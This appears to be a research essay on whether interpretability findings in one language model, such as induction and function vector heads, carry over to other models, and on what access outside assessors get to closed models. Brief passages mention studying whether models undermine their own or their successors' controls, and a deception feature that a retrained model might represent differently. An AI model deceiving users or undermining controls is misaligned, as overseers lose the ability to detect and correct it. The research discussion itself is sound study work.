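Two language models trained on the same text are more like species that evolved separately in similar environments than species that inherited their traits from a common ancestor. The models may arrive at the same solution independently, but only if the text leaves them few alternatives. Shared training data is therefore a reason to expect similar features or a similar general algorithm, but not the same components, which can change with the random seed alone.

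A model can also have mixed ancestry. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which makes their family trees hard to reconstruct, and Levy and Currie note that this undermines inferences from one species to another. Developers likewise merge the parameters of several models, or train one model on text generated by many others. A model's name or maker may then not reliably indicate where a mechanism came from.

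Broad similarities, like ancestry, can also be indirect evidence that a mechanism is shared. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how squid nerves fire, researchers already knew that sodium and potassium had similar effects on the nerves of many other animals, which gave them a reason to think that the detailed mechanism was widespread. Previous-token heads form at similar times in Pythia models of different sizes, which is evidence of the same kind, though only for one family.

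### Three kinds of target

The circle is not much of a problem when the target has open weights. A researcher can intervene on the target directly, and the source's result mainly helps narrow the search. For example, a researcher who knows about S-inhibition heads can look for heads that reduce attention to a repeated name. Levy and Currie would not call this extrapolation, because the conclusion about the target rests on the experiment on the target. Extrapolation is still useful when there are too many open models to test each one, and the researcher can check it on a few chosen at random.

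If outsiders can query a closed model but not inspect it, comparative process tracing can compare only one stage, the output. The model's distinctive errors, the developer's disclosures about training, and results from a varied set of open models may together be enough to reject a claim, or to make a rough claim about the algorithm plausible. They can't establish what a particular ablation would do, because models that give identical answers can respond differently to the same ablation.

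Researchers cannot observe a model that nobody has trained yet. If the developer plans to fine-tune an existing model, what the new model will inherit from it gives some basis for prediction. Otherwise researchers must rely on trends across sizes and training runs, which may not hold when the training recipe changes. Unlike outsiders, however, a developer can make the target resemble the source. Reiss describes how American regulators tested auction rules in the laboratory and then ran the real auctions by the rules that had worked best. Similarly, a developer who wants a known mechanism to reappear could keep the data and design that produced it, although a different random seed alone can change the details.

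Acting on a finding can also make it out of date. Steel discusses an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first, this helped the poorest villagers, who earned wages by harvesting. But two crops required faster harvesting, so landowners rented machines and needed fewer workers. Similarly, a developer might find a feature that is active when a model deceives users, and train the next model to keep that feature inactive. The new model might represent deception differently, and the original finding would then no longer hold because the developer had acted on it.

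### Whether automation makes extrapolation unnecessary

If software could map the relevant circuits of any new model in an afternoon, there would be little reason to guess at them from an older model. A developer with reliable tools and full access should examine its own model, because a direct experiment would be better evidence than shared ancestry or a distinctive error.

But the tools need the same access to a model as a human researcher does. They can't ablate a component of a closed model through its public interface, or examine a model that doesn't exist yet. Automation reduces the work of studying a model directly, but only people with that access can do it.

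The tools also have to be reliable on the new model, and assuming that they are is itself a transport claim. Researchers check extraction methods on models whose circuits they already know, such as GPT-2 small, then trust them on models whose circuits they don't. That trust may be misplaced, since the test that predicts which autoencoder features will recur failed on GPT-2 small until researchers adjusted it. Someone who runs an automated tool on a new model is therefore still extrapolating, but from the tool's past performance rather than from another model's circuit.

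Running interventions on the new model to check the tool's predictions is a good reply to this worry, at least for a developer.

### What outside assessors can examine

In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. This could let some people run direct experiments instead of extrapolating.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions,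 but it can require some redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose tasks are more narrowly defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

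Neither employee-like nor scoped access necessarily includes permission to record or change a model's internal activity. An assessor can review evaluations or read a model's written reasoning without ablating a component. Such an assessor knows far more than the public but must still extrapolate to draw conclusions about the model's circuits. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its assessment is the most likely of the four at OpenAI to involve direct experiments on a model's internals.

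Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development. With early access, an assessor could also experiment on each checkpoint during training, and would then only have to extrapolate from one checkpoint to the next instead of from a different model to the finished one.

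Outsiders benefit from an assessment only if they learn what the assessors found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That assessment wasn't about circuits, but similar redactions to an ablation study could remove the prompts, the intervention or the effect size. Other researchers would then have to take the conclusion on trust and couldn't use the closed model as a source for claims about other models.

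## From a shared mechanism to a claim about capability

Suppose an assessor with full access to a closed model finds a mechanism that researchers know from small open models, and confirms that it has the same effects. The correspondence and invariance premises then hold. But the mechanism is only one part of the model, and a capability belongs to the whole model, so the assessor still needs a reason to conclude anything about what the model can do.

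A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and this may differ from what it usually does. The conditions include the format of the prompt, the examples in it and the number of attempts. Researchers have to state these conditions, because any model can "solve" a problem if the prompt contains the solution. A model may also fail for a superficial reason. For example, a base model can fail just because of the first two tokens of its answer.

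### Four different claims

Someone who has looked for a mechanism M in a target model might go on to claim any of the following:

| Claim about the target | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It can do the task | Right answers from the target on varied prompts, under stated conditions |
| It does the task by M | Interventions on M in the target that change its answers as predicted, with controls for other components |
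| It will fail where M fails | Errors by the target on prompts that M can't handle, or evidence that nothing else in the target handles them |
| It can't do the task because it lacks M | A thorough search for M, and an argument that no other mechanism could do the task |

Testing whether the target can do the task doesn't require knowing anything about M, and an outsider can run the test through a closed model's public interface. Showing that the target uses M requires access to the target's internals.

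Even if the target uses M, it need not fail where M fails, because a second mechanism may correct the errors.

The claim that a model can't do something because it lacks M is the hardest to support. The search for M may have missed it. Even if M is absent, the model may do the task in another way, and ruling that out means considering mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet.

### How induction heads continue a pattern

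In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a prompt to do better on the later part, without changing its parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of this ability in large transformers. This claim about a capability rests largely on a mechanism known from small models.

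Suppose a text begins "Mrs Potter smiled. Mrs" and the model has to predict the next word. A previous token head has marked "Potter" as the word that follows "Mrs", so at the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Potter" and copies it, which raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads as the heads that perform it on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

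A standard transformer with one layer can't form this circuit, because the induction head uses the previous token head's output. But a model that lacks this pair of heads may still be able to continue patterns. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Mamba continues repeated sequences without any attention heads.

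### Evidence that weakens with size

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right token:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

A typical value was 0.4, which means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

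The team studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The timing suggests a connection, but something else could have caused both. For example, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would allow many new mechanisms to form at once.

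They therefore changed the architecture so that a single head could do the whole job. In the modified models, the key that a head uses at each position is a mixture:

key = s × current token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise barely develop it, and appeared earlier in deeper ones.

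The ablations gave the best evidence, showing that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and relied partly on examples there, such as a model with 13 billion parameters in which some induction heads did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another helped to label lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

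Olsson and colleagues rated each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing during training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | None | None | Shows plausibility |
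| Mechanism worked out from parameters | Weak | None | None |
| Similarity to small models | None | None | Analogy |

The last row is an explicit transport claim. Olsson and colleagues found that small and large models looked alike on every measure they had, so the simplest explanation was that both used the same mechanism. They called their case preliminary and indirect, and warned that the mechanism could change later in training even if the score stayed the same.

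### Another kind of head takes over

Researchers also use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". The answer isn't in the prompt, so copying alone can't produce it.

Two teams had found attention heads that seem to carry a compact description of such a task, which they called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function vector heads as follows:

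1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and record a head's average activity.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Insert the average activity into a shuffled prompt, and measure how much more the model favours the right answer.

They then ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with either the highest-scoring induction heads or the highest-scoring function vector heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating function vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size.

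Part of the apparent effect of induction heads came from their overlap with function vector heads. Few heads were in the top 2% for both, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. When the team ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when they lost random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt performance a lot. This control also spares any head that does both jobs, so it shows only that purely inductive heads matter little for these tasks.

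On the loss-based measure, by contrast, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

These results support only part of the original claim. Induction heads help large models predict later tokens, as Olsson and colleagues proposed, though they are probably one contributor among several. They do not drive learning from examples in those models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on that ability, so someone who had studied only that model would have greatly overestimated the importance of induction heads in a larger one.

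The correspondence premise held, since induction heads exist in models of every size tested. Trott considers them especially promising candidates for generalising across models. The inference failed because a different mechanism contributed more in larger models, and because one name referred to two abilities.

### Learning from examples without copying

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. They speculated that models learn the simpler induction mechanism first and build the function vector mechanism from it. If so, a model that never learned to copy might not learn from examples either.

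Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one of them they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the other model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the loss ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying was not simply due to having fewer tokens to learn from.

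At some point during training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads showed the attention pattern of a strong induction head, compared with one head in the modified model. Yet the two models did almost equally well on 34 tasks that usually require a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", averaging 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the modified one. The modified model also formed function vector heads and still depended on them.

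The modified model could learn from examples even though it had few induction heads and copied badly, so those two findings aren't enough to conclude that a model lacks this ability. The experiment doesn't prove that induction heads are unnecessary, because the modified model kept some weak ones. The main comparison used only one random seed, although two further runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

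The modified model scored badly on the loss-based measure, and its score worsened during training even as it learned the tasks. Şahin and colleagues conclude that this measure mainly reflects copying. This also helps explain why Olsson and colleagues had seen so little difference between small and large models.

Other work suggests that "induction" covers several mechanisms. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or concepts alongside heads that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Whether such a model counts as having lost the ability to repeat a text depends on whether the test requires the exact words.

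*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, so the model has to infer an extra step of adding one. It reports heads that work much like induction heads but pass on the function "+1" instead of a token, with similar results in three Llama and Mistral models. If "induction" includes passing on functions, the original hypothesis looks more plausible but is also harder to refute.

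Finding an induction head also doesn't show how much it contributes to in-context copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models it tested. Ablating the top head clearly reduced copying in two Pythia models and an OPT model, but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family. The experiment removed only one head, so other induction heads may have compensated.

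Function vector heads can even suppress the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models examples labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing either group had a large effect but removing both had almost none, so ablating the whole set would have made these heads look irrelevant. One group that suppressed right answers under a rule supported them when the task was to give antonyms. The models were not good at the rules (Pythia-410M got only 54.6% right on one), so the balance between supporting and suppressing heads might differ in a model that had mastered the task.

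### Predicting answers to new inputs

If knowing a mechanism tells researchers what a model can do, it should help them predict how the model will answer unfamiliar prompts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by trying to predict whether each answer would be right.

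Their most successful method checks whether the model has computed the key step of an algorithm. In "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", this step is working out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and here it is the first. The researchers copy the activity that represents this information into a sentence that the model already gets right, such as "After Ann and Tom went to the store, Ann gave a mango to". If the output changes from "Tom" to "Ann", the model has probably computed "first" correctly for the sentence about Mary and John. They repeat this with several sentences and predict a right answer if the change usually occurs.

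The team scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. The method scored best in eight of ten such changes to the five tasks. Its advantage was smaller where researchers know little about the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions with distracting text added, it scored 0.810, against 0.770 for confidence.

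Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions about whole models. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either correctly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on this kind of data. The team then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Some models rejected these strings, some accepted them, and a few classified them by the first bracket alone.

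The models' attention on ordinary strings helped predict which rule they would follow. Some attention heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had already closed from other positions, and models with such a head were more likely to check the nesting. The team could also use information about attention to predict the rule in held-out models.

Some of these heads did not help carry out the rule. Removing the attention patterns improved performance on the new strings in models with one type of head and worsened it in models with another, although both types were associated with correct nesting. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so tests on those strings would have missed most of its effects.

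Huang and colleagues found that causal features gave the most reliable predictions, while Li and colleagues made useful predictions from features that did not cause the behaviour. These results are compatible because the teams asked different questions. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers one model would get right. Li and colleagues used a statistical association across many similar models, much as a doctor can predict the course of a disease from a symptom that doesn't cause it. Such an association may not hold in models trained differently.

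The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition, is now testing such predictions on much harder problems. Each entry receives an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers, and has to predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The plan was to use 180 problems and at least eight models, with the final ranking due on 1 December 2026.

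Before the competition, the organisers tried two simple methods on one model with eight billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of 7.5 points, so it was barely better than chance. A method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Neither method identifies a mechanism, so these results don't show whether a circuit-based method would do better.

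None of these experiments predicts one model's behaviour from another model's internals alone. Huang and colleagues examined the same model whose answers they predicted. Li and colleagues came closest, because they applied a pattern learned from some models to others, but they still had to examine the internals of each new model. In the mathematics competition, every type of model in the hidden test also appears in the public data, so entrants can study each type beforehand.

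Outsiders could run such a test on a closed model by looking for the distinctive errors that a source model's circuit produces. They should publish the errors they expect before querying the target, then check whether predictions based on the circuit are more accurate than simply assuming that the target will make the same errors as the source. If they are not, knowing the mechanism has not helped predict the target's errors.

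### What equal scores can hide

When two models reach the same benchmark score by different mechanisms, the score may be evidence of different capabilities in each. In a related result, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can do almost perfectly on a bracket task with many different attention patterns.

Psychologists have a name for the condition that makes scores comparable. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test with long written questions may lack it, because someone reading in a second language can score lower than an equally good mathematician reading in their first. For language models, the condition is:

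P(score | ability, model) = P(score | ability)

Suppose a test has 100 addition problems, and "ability" means accuracy on problems that a model has never seen. Model A has seen none of the 100 and gets 90% of new problems right, so it should score about 90. Model B memorised 80 of the answers during training and gets half of new problems right, so it should also score about 90, from the 80 memorised answers and 10 of the remaining 20. With the same ability, B would have scored about 50 if it had not seen the test. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance, and A and B's equal scores do not show equal ability.

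Something similar happened in the experiment by Şahin and colleagues. Their ordinary and modified models had nearly equal scores, but in some tasks the right answer also appeared among the examples, where a model could copy it. When they removed examples with the same answer, the ordinary model's score fell from 20.6% to 15.1% and the modified model's rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. The new test may also be somewhat unfair, because training had made the modified model less likely to repeat text, which is an advantage when the right answer is never a repetition.

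In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a stricter, realist view of test validity. On this view, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It isn't enough for the scores to correlate with other tests or be useful for prediction. Model B's score fails this standard because most of it comes from memory. Interpretability could help establish this kind of validity by showing what produces a model's right answers.

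The view is harder to apply if a capability is just what a model can do under suitable conditions. Saying that the ability to add causes right answers to additions is then close to saying that a model adds correctly because it can. A realist can reply that the cause is whatever inside the model lets it handle new sums. The mechanism may differ between models, so two models can have the same capability without sharing M. Critics can answer that the label "ability to add" then explains little until someone finds the mechanism, and that it is enough to test a model widely and report the conditions. Both sides have reason to prefer newly generated problems, because they make it harder for a model to score well from memory.
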